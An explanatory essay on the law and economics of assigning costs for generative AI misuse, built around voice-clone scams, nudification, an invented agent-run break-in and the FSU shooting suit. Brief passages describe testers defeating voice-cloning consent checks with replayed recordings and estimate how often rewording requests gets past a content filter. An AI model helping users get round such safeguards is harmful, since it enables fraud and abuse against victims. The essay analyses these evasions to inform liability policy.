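# Who Should Bear the Costs of Preventing Generative AI Misuse: Developers, Deployers or the Public

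## The parties, the harms and the economic terms

Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound and computer code on request. Some people use them to commit fraud, make sexual images of people without their consent, break into computers or plan violence. Misuse here means deliberately using such a system to harm someone else. It excludes harm that a system causes without any user's bad intent, through error or by acting in ways nobody asked for. Several parties besides the wrongdoer could help prevent misuse, but every step they could take requires money or time or removes useful features. Economists have long studied how tort law, under which injured people sue those they hold responsible, divides such costs.

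### A cloned voice, from the model to the victim

On the morning of 14 May 2026, Deborah Del Mastro, of Martinez, California, answered a call from an unidentified number. A man said he had her daughter, and then she heard her daughter crying. In *The Worst Day of My Life*, her testimony to the US Senate's committee on aging, Del Mastro (2026) wrote, "IT WAS HER VOICE." The man kept her on the phone for five and a half hours and sent her, and later her husband, from shop to shop to transfer money to Mexico. They sent $5,400 in four transfers, and the money could be collected in cash almost at once. When the man said he had released her daughter, Del Mastro rang her and found that she was at work. WSLS (2026) reported that Del Mastro cannot get the money back.

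*Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice* (Leib, 2026) described the use of AI only as suspected, and police were still investigating in late May. Neither account names a tool. But if the voice was a clone, the scam passed through a chain of parties, and most of them could have done something to prevent it.

The developer is the organisation that trains a model and decides how to release it, and the deployer is the business that offers the model to users in its own product or service. In voice cloning, one company often does both, and it could require proof that the speaker consents. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, published in 2025, found that four of six companies took no basic steps against unauthorised cloning. At ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, users only had to tick a box saying that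 the speaker had given permission, according to NBC Miami. Resemble AI asked for a live recording, but testers got round this by playing an old recording from a computer. Descript made users record a specific consent statement, which is hard to fake except by first cloning the voice at another company. One firm's safeguards are therefore less effective while its competitors stay lax. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America (2026) filed a complaint alleging that Speechify still had virtually no meaningful safeguards. Where the developer and deployer are separate firms, the deployer could check consent and the developer could refuse to supply deployers that don't.

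The user is the man on the phone. He could have left Del Mastro alone, and most people would want him to pay, but courts can seldom make a wrongdoer like him do so.

The next group is the platforms, the intermediaries that carry the harmful output or its proceeds. Here they were the phone network, the money-transfer firms and the shops that act for them. In *The AI Deception Machine*, testimony for the same Senate hearing, Winters (2026) calls the whole sequence the "scam stack", in which data brokers sell details that help scammers pick targets, caller-ID spoofing and advertising systems deliver the approach, and payment firms move the money. A transfer firm could hold a customer's first payment abroad for a day, or train clerks to ask frightened customers who told them to send the money. Del Mastro's testimony shows how little one obstacle achieves alone. When she could not send the $500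 from a Safeway (she does not say why), she sent it from a Walgreens. Economists call this displacement, in which misuse moves to another tool, platform or victim when one is better protected.

Del Mastro herself could have called her daughter before paying. A Connecticut mother did so, even though the scammer had told her that her daughter's phone was confiscated, and her call stopped a $25,000 scam, according to IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Woman Heard Daughter Sobbing 'Mom' on the Phone*. Del Mastro had reason to fear making that call, though it looks like the cheapest precaution of all. The man had said that she would not see her daughter again if they lost touch, so as far as she knew, hanging up to check might get her daughter killed.

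It is hard to say how common such scams are. Americans reported $20.87 billion in scam losses to the FBI in 2025, according to Winters, and WSLS gives the FBI's figure for AI-related scams that year as $893 million, about 4 percent of the total. The true share is probably higher, because victims often cannot tell whether AI was used.

### Three more cases

Molly Kelley, a Minnesota law student, learned that a close family friend had used a "nudification" site, which turns photographs of clothed people into fake nudes, on pictures of her and about 80 other women. She found no law that applied, according to The 19th's *Minnesota passes the nation's first ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), because the man had kept the images on his computer rather than distributing them, and possessing them was not a crime when the women were adults. The photographs came from the women's private Facebook pages,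 according to the Minnesota Legislature's *Victims ask lawmakers to ban nudification technology for photos*, and one of the women told a committee that she was afraid to leave her house for weeks. Since the women had already shared their pictures only with friends, the one precaution left was to post nothing, and Kelley did wipe her social media afterwards. The state then passed a law that forbids services to offer nudification and allows the people depicted to sue, according to the Minnesota Legislature's *New law bans access to nudification technology*. A federal appeals court temporarily blocked the law after a challenge by xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

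Grok also shows how the roles can overlap. xAI trained the model, and the social network X offered it to users and carried the images it made. The 19th cites an estimate of more than 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon have sued over such images.

The computer break-in is an invented example. An accountancy firm with twelve staff is two months behind on a security update. An attacker gives a list of several thousand small firms to an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself with software tools. The agent finds the gap left by the missing update and copies the clients' tax records, and the attacker demands money for them. The attacker may have rented the agent from a company that can monitor accounts and close them. Or he may be running an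 open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, with no company monitoring its use. The firm could have installed the update, but its clients could have done very little to protect their records.

The last case is the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A survivor has brought a federal suit against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies, claiming that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack (Sutton, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*, 2026). Florida's attorney general sued the company in June 2026 and in September sought to halt its development work (WFSU News, *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development*, 2026). In response to one suit over the shooting, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented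 the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The people on the campus could have taken no useful precaution, and prevention is difficult for a developer too. A factual answer about firearms may go to a hunter or a novelist as well as to a murderer, and a developer that cannot tell them apart can only withhold it from all of them or from none.

### Who acts, who pays, who is left with the loss

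People who ask who should "bear the cost" of misuse may have any of three questions in mind, and the answers can differ.

A precaution, or care, is any step that costs something and lowers the chance or size of a harm. For example, the company that makes a voice clone is the obvious party to check that the speaker consented. Much of the economic argument is about identifying the least-cost avoider, the party who can prevent a given harm at the lowest cost.

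A statute that puts a duty on developers does not settle who ultimately pays for it, and often somebody else does. If the voice company raises its subscription price, its customers pay for the check. If competition keeps the price down, the shareholders pay, or the staff do through lower wages. If the government subsidises the check, taxpayers pay. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* that developers and deployers can also settle by contract how to share the risk.

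**Residual loss** is the harm that still occurs after everyone has taken the care they should. Some scammers will get past a good consent check, and someone must then bear the $5,400 loss. At present, that is Del Mastro. A legislature could put the loss on the transfer firm, the voice company or a public fund without changing who runs the check or who pays for it.

"The public" also needs to be divided, into potential victims, ordinary users and taxpayers. Ordinary users, such as a narrator who clones her own voice to speed up editing, pay higher prices or lose features when a company tightens its controls. Taxpayers fund the police, the courts and any subsidy. One person may belong to all three groups, and a given measure can help her in one capacity and burden her in another. For example, Ferraro (2026), in *Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro*, recommends public education, with classes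 at senior centres and advice through doctors and pharmacists. If the state runs the classes, taxpayers pay for the teachers and potential victims give up their time to attend.

### Minimising the total

The economic analysis of tort aims to minimize the sum of precaution costs and expected harm. Expected harm is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. Precaution costs include everything given up to take a precaution, so the honest narrator's lost time and the hunter's unanswered question count as well as the company's spending. This goal allows for some misuse. Shutting down every voice-cloning service would prevent some scams, but it would also end all the legitimate uses, which might be worth more.

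The best-known version of the test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner's duty of care depends on the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of the accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). Care is due when B < P × L. Economists apply this Hand formula to one precaution at a time, so a further precaution is due when it costs less than the expected harm it prevents.

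The step-by-step form matters. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that a scammer will use a voice-cloning service to cause a $100,000 loss.

| Care taken | Yearly cost of care | Chance of the loss | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tick-box only | $0 | 10% | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Recorded consent statement | $3,000 | 4% | $4,000 | $7,000 |
| Consent statement and staff review | $6,500 | 2% | $2,000 | $8,500 |

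The consent statement costs $3,000 and removes $6,000 of expected harm (6 percent of $100,000), so due care requires it. Due care does not require staff review, which costs another $3,500 and removes only $2,000 more, a net loss of $1,500. Comparing the whole package with doing nothing would hide that loss, because the two measures together cost $6,500 and prevent $8,000 of expected harm. At the best level of care, a residual expected loss of $4,000 a year remains, which somebody has to bear.

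No such table exists for real cases. Nobody has a good figure for the chance that a particular safeguard would have stopped a particular gunman, and any dollar value for what happened to Kelley is open to dispute. The formula still helps show what people disagree about. Two people who differ over staff review may disagree about its cost, how many scams it stops or how bad those scams are, and each question requires different evidence.

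### The liability rules on a $100,000 loss

Liability rules determine when a party must compensate a victim, which affects how much care the parties take beforehand. Suppose a cloned-voice scam costs a victim $100,000 and the victim sues the voice service.

Under **negligence**, the service pays only if it took less care than the law required and that failure caused the loss. If the law required a consent statement, a service that relied on a tick-box would owe $100,000. It would owe nothing if it had used the consent statement and a scammer still got past it, and the victim would bear the loss.

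Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, explains that courts usually judge negligence by what a reasonably prudent person would have done, and that meeting industry standards is not a sufficient defence if the whole industry lags behind. The four tick-box companies therefore could not excuse themselves merely by showing that the others did the same. Choi adds that courts often dismiss negligence claims for purely financial loss, and often find emotional distress insufficient without some physical injury. Del Mastro lost money and Kelley suffered distress, so either claim might fail against a careless company before a court applied the Hand formula.

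Under **strict liability**, the service pays for the harm it caused whether or not it took enough care. It would owe the $100,000 even if it had used both the consent statement and the staff review. At the best level of care in the table above, $4,000 of expected harm remains, which the service would bear under strict liability and victims would bear under negligence.

**Comparative negligence** reduces a victim's compensation in proportion to the victim's own fault. If a jury puts 20 percent of the fault on the victim for sending the money without checking, the award falls from $100,000 to $80,000. Under the harsher rule of contributory negligence, a victim who was even 1 percent at fault would get nothing.

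Suppose a victim loses $100,000, and the jury puts 10 percent of the fault on the service and 70 percent on the scammer. Under **several liability**, each pays only its own share, so the service owes $10,000 and the scammer owes $70,000. If the scammer has vanished, the victim recovers only $10,000.

Under **joint and several liability**, the victim may collect the whole $80,000 from either of them, and in practice will collect it from the service. The service may then try to recover the scammer's $70,000 share, but its prospects are no better than the victim's were.

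These sums depend on the percentages of fault that jurors assign, and Nguyen and colleagues tested how people assign them. They asked 199 Americans to divide the fault in invented cases, including a fake kidnapping that used a voice cloned from TikTok videos. Thirty-six percent of the participants put some of the blame on the AI system itself, which cannot be a defendant or pay anything. When the researchers told them so and asked them to divide the fault again, blame moved to the victim or the system's user in 27 to 73 percent of the relevant answers, depending on the counting method, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. But under comparative negligence, each percentage point of fault assigned to the victim reduces the award on a $100,000 loss by $1,000.

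## The least-cost avoider, and who it might be

Jurors who divide a $100,000 loss by percentages consider how each party behaved, while economists who study tort law mostly ask who could prevent the next loss at the lowest cost. The economists' idea comes partly from an argument about cattle.

### When liability makes no difference

Coase (1960) argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* that restraining A from harming B also harms A, so the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm rather than simply to restrain A. In one of his examples, a confectioner's machinery disturbs the doctor next door, and protecting the doctor's work means making fewer sweets. With AI misuse, the conflict is between victims and honest users, since few people would count a scammer's lost income as a cost. Tight controls on voice cloning help protect people like Del Mastro but hurt the narrator who clones her own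 voice.

Coase then argued that if people could bargain for free, they would take the same precautions whoever was liable. Suppose a farmer spends $10 growing a crop worth $12, and a neighbour's cattle trample $3 of it. If the cattle-raiser is liable for the $3, he would rather pay the farmer $2.50 to leave the field unplanted, and the farmer would accept because he makes only $2 from the crop. If the cattle-raiser is not liable, the farmer spends $10 to harvest $9 of crop, so he stops planting without being paid to. The field is left unplanted either way, and liability affects only how much money each man has. The farmer is the cheaper avoider, and he takes the precaution even when the law makes his neighbour liable for the loss.

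Free bargaining is a demanding assumption. Calabresi and Melamed (1972) point out in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* that it requires perfect knowledge and no obstacles to negotiation, including the cost of excluding people who would benefit from a bargain without paying for it. Del Mastro would have had to know in advance which voice service a stranger would use, then negotiate with it alongside millions of other parents, each of whom would do better by letting the rest pay.

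Bargaining with the scammer would be worse, because paying people not to commit fraud gives everyone a reason to threaten it. Coase noticed a mild form of this problem in which a cattle-raiser might enlarge his herd just to extract a bigger payment. He treated such manoeuvres as preliminaries that would not change the final outcome, but a scammer who fakes kidnappings makes all his money from threats.

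Developers and deployers, by contrast, already have contracts with each other. If a legislature puts a loss on the deployer when the developer could have prevented it more cheaply, the deployer can pay for a safer model or change supplier. A mistake that leaves the loss on someone with no contract with either is much harder to undo. Calabresi and Melamed therefore argue that when nobody is sure who the cheapest avoider is, the cost should go to the party that can most easily induce that avoider to act. For most misuse, that would mean placing the cost on a business in the middle of the chain rather than on the victim.

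### Avoiding, weighing and acting

Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor, defined the cheapest cost avoider in 1970 with a thought experiment. If the loss from a scam fell on somebody picked at random, who could pay any of the parties to behave differently, the cheapest cost avoider would be the party most worth paying. That person might pay the voice service to check consent, the transfer firm to hold the money or Del Mastro to ring her daughter, and would choose whichever payment saved the most overall.

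The definition appears in a footnote in *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish translation of Calabresi and Hirschoff's (1972) article on strict liability. The article's example shows how the law can waste money by placing the burden on the wrong party. An injurer could prevent a $100 accident for $5, and the victim could prevent it for $50. If any fault by the victim bars her claim, the injurer can skip the $5 precaution because he knows she will either spend the $50 or lose in court. If she spends the $50, she prevents the accident for $45 more than necessary.

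Calabresi and Hirschoff wanted to spare courts from estimating accident and precaution costs for the Hand formula. Under their test, the court decides only which party was in the best position to compare those costs and act on the comparison. They add that when one party is better placed to compare and another to act, the court has to weigh the parties' relative advantages.

In the kidnapping scam, different parties had these abilities. Del Mastro could take the precaution that required the least money and effort, a phone call, but she was badly placed to weigh it, given the man's threats. The voice service is better placed to weigh a precaution because it can count how many honest customers give up when it asks for a recorded statement, and compare that with its fraud complaints. The transfer firm is well placed to act because it briefly holds the money. The developer of an open-weight model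 can test it before release, when the developer may be the best judge of the risks, but after release it can't alter the copies that people have downloaded.

Identifying the least-cost avoider does not depend on who has the most money. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, reports a proposal to make AI developers or manufacturers liable because they can better absorb or spread the costs. That may be a good reason to assign them the residual loss, but a party can be an excellent insurer against harms it cannot prevent, as a public compensation fund would be.

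The test is also separate from blame, although both can point to the same person. The scammer is the most blameworthy party and, on the bare definition, also the least-cost avoider, because not committing fraud costs nothing. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) accordingly suggest in *Mapping AI Policy* that for intentional misuse the principle may point to the end user. Courts often can't reliably reach such people, so it is more useful to ask who could prevent the misuse at the next-lowest cost.

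### The argument for the developer

The case for making developers answer for misuse borrows from product safety, and it has three premises:

1. Some of a product's many users will misuse it, whatever the warnings tell them.
2. One change to the product protects everybody, while users and victims would have to repeat their own precautions indefinitely.
3. The developer understands the model better than anyone further down the chain, so it can find the right change most cheaply.

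A story from aviation supports the first premise. Bomber pilots kept retracting the landing gear when they meant to move the flaps, because the two controls were side by side and felt alike. Telling pilots to be careful did little. Engineers then attached a small rubber wheel to the landing-gear control so a tired pilot could feel which control he was holding.

Misuse is as predictable as pilot error, but that doesn't mean a design change can prevent it. The rubber wheel works because it helps a pilot who wants to land safely identify the right control. It would also help a pilot who wanted to wreck the plane. A malicious user looks for gaps in a safeguard, as Consumer Reports' testers did with the live-recording check, and can do so after the designer has committed to it.

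Filters work less well against malicious users than careless ones, partly because malicious users keep trying. Suppose a filter blocks 95 percent of harmful requests and each attempt is independent of the last. A careless user who makes one bad request has a 5 percent chance of getting through. A malicious user who rewords his request 20 times has a 64 percent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the service closes his account after three attempts, his chance falls to about 14 percent, at least until he opens another account. Monitoring accounts may therefore do more to stop malicious users than improving the filter, but only a company that runs the model for its users can monitor their accounts.

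The second premise leaves out the burden that a central change places on every honest user, though it's right that the change protects every potential victim. If a check takes 20 cents' worth of time a year from each of ten million users, it costs $2 million a year and has to prevent at least that much harm to be worthwhile. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that controls are less precise the further upstream they are, because the same ability produces both phishing emails and ordinary marketing copy.

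The third premise has some scholarly support, but it is weaker than Trout's citations suggest. Trout cites Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, as well as Price and Cohen, for the finding that developers tend to be the least-cost avoiders. The operator of an AI system can do less to prevent harm as the system becomes more autonomous, or as the developer comes to know more than the operator. But Price and Cohen were writing about medical AI, and Curl and Rozenshtein quote them as concluding that neither the developer nor the hospital is "precisely in position to be the cheapest cost avoider."

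The reasons Trout gives fit accidents better than misuse. When a medical system misreads a scan, the developer may well know the most about why. But when a man clones the voice of a stranger's daughter, the harm depends mostly on how he intends to use it, which he knows better than the developer does. Autonomy may still help the argument in one way, because when a provider hosts an agent that carries out a break-in by itself, every step runs on the provider's computers and gives the provider a chance to notice.

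### The argument for the deployer or the user

Jack Solowey of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticised the FAIRR Act in The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations*. This US Senate bill would make AI providers liable when people use their tools to break securities law, unless the providers had taken reasonable preventive steps. Solowey argues that a broker using a general-purpose model knows what it is using the model for. Checking one known activity costs less than designing a programme against every possible violation, and a broker already employs compliance staff who can do this. Even for an individual without such staff, he thinks legal advice about a specific plan would usually be cheaper than a developer's attempt to foresee all plans.

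But knowing the purpose prevents harm only when the person who knows it wants to prevent harm. That is a fair assumption about a broker who could lose their licence. A scammer also knows his purpose, but he intends the harm and will not seek legal advice. When the user is malicious, the argument has to rest on the deployer, which knows only what it can infer from the user's account and requests. That is often more than the developer knows, but much less than the broker knows in Solowey's example.

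The cost comparison also depends on the number of deployers. A check that costs one firm $2,000 is cheaper than a developer's $1 million programme. But if a thousand firms each need the check, they spend $2 million in total, and the developer's programme is cheaper, provided it works as well.

Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, warn that the business in direct contact with the user may have neither the knowledge nor the power to fix a model. They divide responsibility according to what caused the failure. For example, if a car park uses AI to read number plates and the country changes the design of its plates, the developer should be liable for the errors. If somebody gets in with a fake plate, the car park should be liable, since it is closer to people who try to deceive the system. This is similar to the distinction between careless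 and malicious users. But for a chatbot that its developer keeps updating, Kretschmer and colleagues would hold developer and deployer jointly liable even for deliberate manipulation, because correcting the system takes both of them.

Solowey also makes a separate argument. He expects plaintiffs to sue AI providers because providers are prominent and look able to pay, which would leave providers paying for harm when other people are directly responsible. This objection to pursuing deep pockets would hold even if the provider were the least-cost avoider in a particular case.

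### The argument for the public

A third position is that society should mostly prepare for misuse instead of trying to keep dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands. Curl and Rozenshtein recommend strengthening defences where possible, arguing that restricting capabilities is difficult and can damage useful ones. They cite Helen Toner's 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* in support. The least-cost argument for this position is that withholding a capability only delays access to it, because people will soon be able to download what one company can withhold today. Banks, software makers and families will have to adapt in any case, so asking them to do it now adds little to the total cost.

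It is hard to deny that capabilities spread, but slowing their spread can be worth paying for. A control that costs $1 million a year and prevents $3 million of harm each year is worth buying even if it works for only one year. Defenders can also use that year to repair the weaknesses that the new capability exposes.

The claim that people will adapt anyway doesn't hold for some harms, because there is nothing they can do about them. Curl and Rozenshtein give nuclear weapons as a case where reducing the attacker's capabilities is the only viable approach. On a much smaller scale, the women in Kelley's case also had little defence.

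The cost of a defence depends on which part of the public bears it. A software maker can send a security update to every customer at once. A family code word, which a caller must give before the family believes a claim of kidnapping, costs almost nothing, but every family has to agree on one and remember it in a panic. The argument for placing the burden on the public is strongest when "the public" means institutions that can protect many people together, and those institutions are much like the central designer in the argument for the developer.

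### The four cases

In Del Mastro's case, the transfer firm looks like the best candidate. A one-day hold would have worked whatever tool the man used, or even if he had used a human impressionist. A consent check works only at the service that runs it. Del Mastro learned the truth the same day, so a hold would probably have saved most of the $5,400. The answer would change if delaying honest remittances, which can be urgent, cost more than the scams that the holds stopped.

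In Kelley's case, the least-cost avoider was fairly clearly the deployer. The man kept the images on his own computer, so no platform had a chance to catch them. If a site that exists to make fake nudes of real people refused to make them, little of value to anyone else would be lost. A general image generator such as Grok has a harder task, because it must distinguish such requests from requests for swimwear advertisements. But one group of companies trained Grok, offered it to users and distributed the images, so there is little reason to argue about which of them should act.

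The least-cost avoider is less clear for the break-in, because the answer depends on how many victims one counts. Suppose the update costs each accountancy firm $200 in staff time. For a single firm, no other precaution is likely to be cheaper. But if the attacker's list holds 3,000 firms, the updates cost $600,000, and a company hosting the agent might stop the whole campaign by closing one account. The updates also keep out every other attacker who knows about the gap, though. And if the attacker is running an open-weight model on his own machine, there is no account to close, so the firms are again the cheapest avoiders.

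The least-cost avoider of the shooting may not be in the AI industry. Withholding facts about firearms from everyone would be costly, and might not have stopped one determined man. But if a user describes a plan to kill people, the company running the chatbot is the only business that can see it, and so may be the least-cost avoider. OpenAI and its opponents dispute whether the gunman's conversations gave that kind of warning. If the conversations gave no such warning, the least-cost precaution was probably something outside the industry, such as the rules on who can obtain a gun.

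Picking one party for each harm assumes that one party's care makes everyone else's unnecessary. *Sharing Residual Liability* (Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi, 2016) re-examines the cheapest-cost-avoider principle and finds that sharing the loss may be better than putting all of it on one side. In Del Mastro's case, a hold on payments would not protect a customer too frightened to cancel, and a consent check might have kept the man from getting the voice. If the transfer firm carried the entire loss, the voice service would have no financial reason to replace its tick-box.

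## Bilateral precaution: when more than one party should take care

Suppose a voice-cloning service can check consent for $10,000 a year and a money-transfer firm can screen payments for $15,000. If the firm's screening would still prevent more than $15,000 of harm a year after the service has started checking, it is worth having both. Economists call this bilateral precaution, even when more than two parties can affect the risk. A court looking for the least-cost avoider, however, would pick only the voice service.

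### The model

The standard model dates from Brown's *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability* (1973). One party spends x on care and the other spends y. The expected loss, L(x, y), falls as either of them spends more. The aim is to minimise the total:

x + y + L(x, y)

When the combined cost of precautions and expected losses is at its minimum, the last dollar each party spends on precaution lowers the expected loss by exactly one dollar, given what the other is spending. This is the Hand formula applied to both parties together, so nobody can work out how careful one party should be without some idea of what the other can do. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) gives an everyday example. Most people would say that someone getting out of a parked car should look before opening the door, and that cyclists need not ride so slowly that they could stop for any door. That judgement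 already takes into account how easily each could prevent the crash.

Two precautions are **substitutes** when one makes the other less valuable. If a consent check keeps some scammers from getting a cloned voice, a hold on payments has fewer scams left to stop. Precautions are **complements** when one makes the other more valuable. If a developer hides an inaudible watermark in all the speech its model produces and a phone company scans calls for it, neither measure is useful without the other. If L is the expected loss and x and y are the two parties' levels of precaution, ∂²L/∂x∂y is positive for substitutes and negative for complements.

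The distinction between substitutes and complements matters most when one party fails to take its precaution. If the voice service keeps its tick-box, the transfer firm should screen harder, because its screening can substitute for a better check by the voice service. If the developer drops the watermark, the phone company should stop paying to scan for it, because there is nothing left to detect.

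*System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) compares three ways in which separate efforts can combine to make a computer system reliable. Each has a counterpart in AI misuse.

With **total effort**, the chance of success depends on the sum of what everyone puts in, as it might when several AI companies search for the accounts of one fraud ring and pool what they find. If nobody coordinates them, the company with the most to gain per dollar of effort does all the searching and the others free-ride. That company searches too little because it ignores the benefit to the others, and it may not be the one that could search at the lowest cost.

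In a **weakest-link** problem, the party that takes the least care determines how well everyone is protected. For example, a scammer can use whichever voice-cloning service has the weakest consent checks, so no company has much reason to be stricter than the laxest one. Adding more companies makes the problem worse because it raises the chance that one of them finds care very expensive.

In a **best-shot** case, only the highest effort counts. If several companies each build a detector for cloned speech and agree to share them, everyone will use the best one, and the money spent on the others is wasted. The company that can build it most cheaply should do the work alone.

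These cases call for different liability rules. For total effort, Varian finds that a court can put the whole loss on the party with the lowest cost of care, and the same reasoning applies to the best shot. This rule fails for the weakest link, where one party's care is worthless without everyone else's, so the court has to hold every party to a standard of due care. With a common standard, each company also knows it won't be the only one paying for a consent check.

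The analysis so far treats the wrongdoer's behaviour as fixed. Varian's paper ends with a short model of an attacker who chooses how hard to try. If effort costs the defender less, relative to what is at stake, than it costs the attacker, the attacker gives up and the defender spends just enough to keep him away. If the comparison goes the other way, the defender spends as much as it can and the attacker carries on. The model is very simple, but it suggests that reducing what a scammer can earn may do more good than adding another obstacle. Because attackers respond to precautions, L should be the loss that remains after scammers have adapted, which is harder to estimate than the loss on the day a safeguard starts.

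### Three parties and one loss

The following example is invented, with figures in thousands of dollars a year. It costs a developer 10 to check consent, a platform 15 to screen payments, and potential victims 30 to protect themselves. The scammer is not in the table because courts can seldom make him pay.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 100 | 100 |
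| Developer | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Platform | 15 | 55 | 70 |
| Victim | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Developer and platform | 25 | 25 | **50** |
| Developer and victim | 40 | 35 | 75 |
| Platform and victim | 45 | 38 | 83 |
| All three | 55 | 18 | 73 |

The total is lowest, at 50, when only the developer and the platform take care. The precautions are substitutes. The victim's precaution costs 30 and removes 40 of expected loss if nobody else is careful, but only 7 if both businesses are. It therefore looks worthwhile when considered by itself, but isn't when both businesses take care.

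The next table shows what the parties would do under each liability rule if they knew the figures and cared only about their own costs.

| Rule | Who takes care | Developer bears | Platform bears | Victim bears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Victim | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Strict liability on the developer alone | Developer | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Negligence, with due care set for developer and platform | Developer and platform | 10 | 15 | 25 | 50 |
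| Strict liability on the developer, with a negligent platform also liable | Developer and platform | 35 | 15 | 0 | 50 |

With no liability, neither business has a financial reason to take precautions. The victim faces a loss of 100 and spends 30 to reduce it to 60. The total cost of 90 is the highest in the table because prevention is left to the party who is worst at it.

Strict liability on the developer alone is a large improvement. The developer spends 10 to cut its expected liability from 100 to 50. But the platform owes nothing whatever it does, so it doesn't screen payments, even though screening would cost 15 and save 25. The developer would be willing to pay the platform 15 or a little more to screen, but voice companies and money-transfer firms usually have no contract with each other.

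Under negligence, both the developer and the platform take care. If the platform skipped its screening while the developer did its part, the expected loss would be 50 and the platform would have to pay it. Even if the court charged it only for the extra 25 that its carelessness caused, the platform would rather spend 15 on screening. The developer likewise prefers spending 10 on care to paying for an extra 30 in losses. The victim bears the remaining expected loss of 25. She takes no precautions, because spending 30 would reduce that loss by only 7.

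The last rule produces the same precautions and the same total, but the developer bears the residual 25 instead of the victim. It works only if a careless platform expects to pay more than 30 percent of the loss, because screening costs 15 and the expected loss without it is 50 when the developer is careful. If juries tended to put 80 percent of the fault on the developer, the platform would save money by not screening.

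The last two rules are equally good at getting the parties to take care, but neither is easy to apply. Shavell points out that a court setting due care for one party usually has to work out, at least roughly, what the other should have done. To set due care for the platform in this example, the court would need to know that screening saves 25 when the developer is careful and 45 when nobody is.

### When the victim can help cheaply

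Now suppose the victim's precaution costs 5 instead of 30, perhaps because a bank has made it easy to name a relative who must approve any large transfer. The total cost is still 50 when only the two businesses take care, but it falls to 48 when all three do (30 for care and 18 in expected loss), so the victim should now take care too.

Strict liability on the developer, with a negligent platform also liable, no longer gives the best result. The victim is compensated whether or not she takes care, so she has no financial reason to spend 5 on precautions, and the total cost stays at 50. Changing this requires a defence of victim fault. Under contributory negligence, a careless victim would bear the whole expected loss of 25, while a careful one would spend 5 and receive full compensation for any loss. She therefore takes care, and the total cost falls to 48.

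Comparative negligence can do the same if it reduces a careless victim's award by enough. When the court cuts her award by some fraction, she loses that fraction of 25. She saves 5 by not taking care, so the cut must be more than 20 percent to outweigh her saving.

This defence is unnecessary under ordinary negligence when both businesses take due care, because the victim then bears the remaining loss herself. She chooses to be careful because her total cost is 23 with care (5 for precautions plus a remaining loss of 18) and 25 without it. Shavell shows that this holds generally when courts set due care correctly and everyone meets it. If some businesses are careless, a victim may count on collecting from one of them, which makes the defence useful again.

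A defence of victim fault can also weaken businesses' precautions if courts ask too much of victims. Suppose the precaution still costs 30 and a court wrongly demands it. The victim would rather bear the loss of 25 than spend 30. The developer then escapes liability and has no financial reason to check consent.

The gain from the victim's care in this example is only 2 out of 50. A real legal system could easily spend more than that arguing in each case about what a frightened parent should have done. The model also assumes that compensation makes victims whole, so they don't mind being harmed. Shavell limits that assumption mainly to property losses. Nobody could pay Molly Kelley enough to make her indifferent to what was done with her photographs. We would also need evidence to know whether compensation makes real victims careless.

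### How much of the activity

The choice between the last two rules didn't affect anyone's care in these examples, but it can greatly affect how much of the risky activity people do. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) introduced this distinction between care and **activity level**. A motorist who keeps to the speed limit is taking care, but every extra mile still adds a little risk to pedestrians. Under negligence, careful motorists pay nothing for that risk, so they will drive even when a trip matters little to them. Under strict liability, they pay for the accidents they cause, so they drive only when a trip is worth the added risk.

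The same thing can happen with a voice-cloning service. If a victim's cost is again 30 and the figures apply to each block of 10,000 accounts the developer opens, each block costs society 50: 10 for the consent check, 15 for payment screening and 25 in residual loss. The first block is worth 100 to its users, the second 60, the third 30, the fourth 15 and the fifth 5, and the developer can charge them what the service is worth. The last few blocks might be free trials that people open out of curiosity.

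The best choice is to open two blocks, which are worth 160 and cost 100, for a net benefit of 60. Under a negligence rule, the developer pays only for its consent check, at 10 a block, so it opens four blocks, which are worth 205 and cost 200. The net benefit falls to 5 even though everyone has taken due care. If the developer also bears the residual loss, it pays 35 a block and stops at two.

This is why only the party that bears the residual loss has reason to cut back its activity. The others avoid liability by taking due care, so they ignore the harm that their extra activity causes. Even strict liability is imperfect. The developer would open a block worth 40 that costs society 50, because the platform pays 15 of that for screening.

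Courts rarely treat too much activity as negligence, though doing so could in principle fix the problem. Shavell explains that they would have to decide how many miles someone ought to drive, or how much an industry ought to produce, which means judging what the activity is worth to the people who do it. A judge can much more easily say that a voice service should check consent than that it should have had 20,000 customers instead of 40,000.

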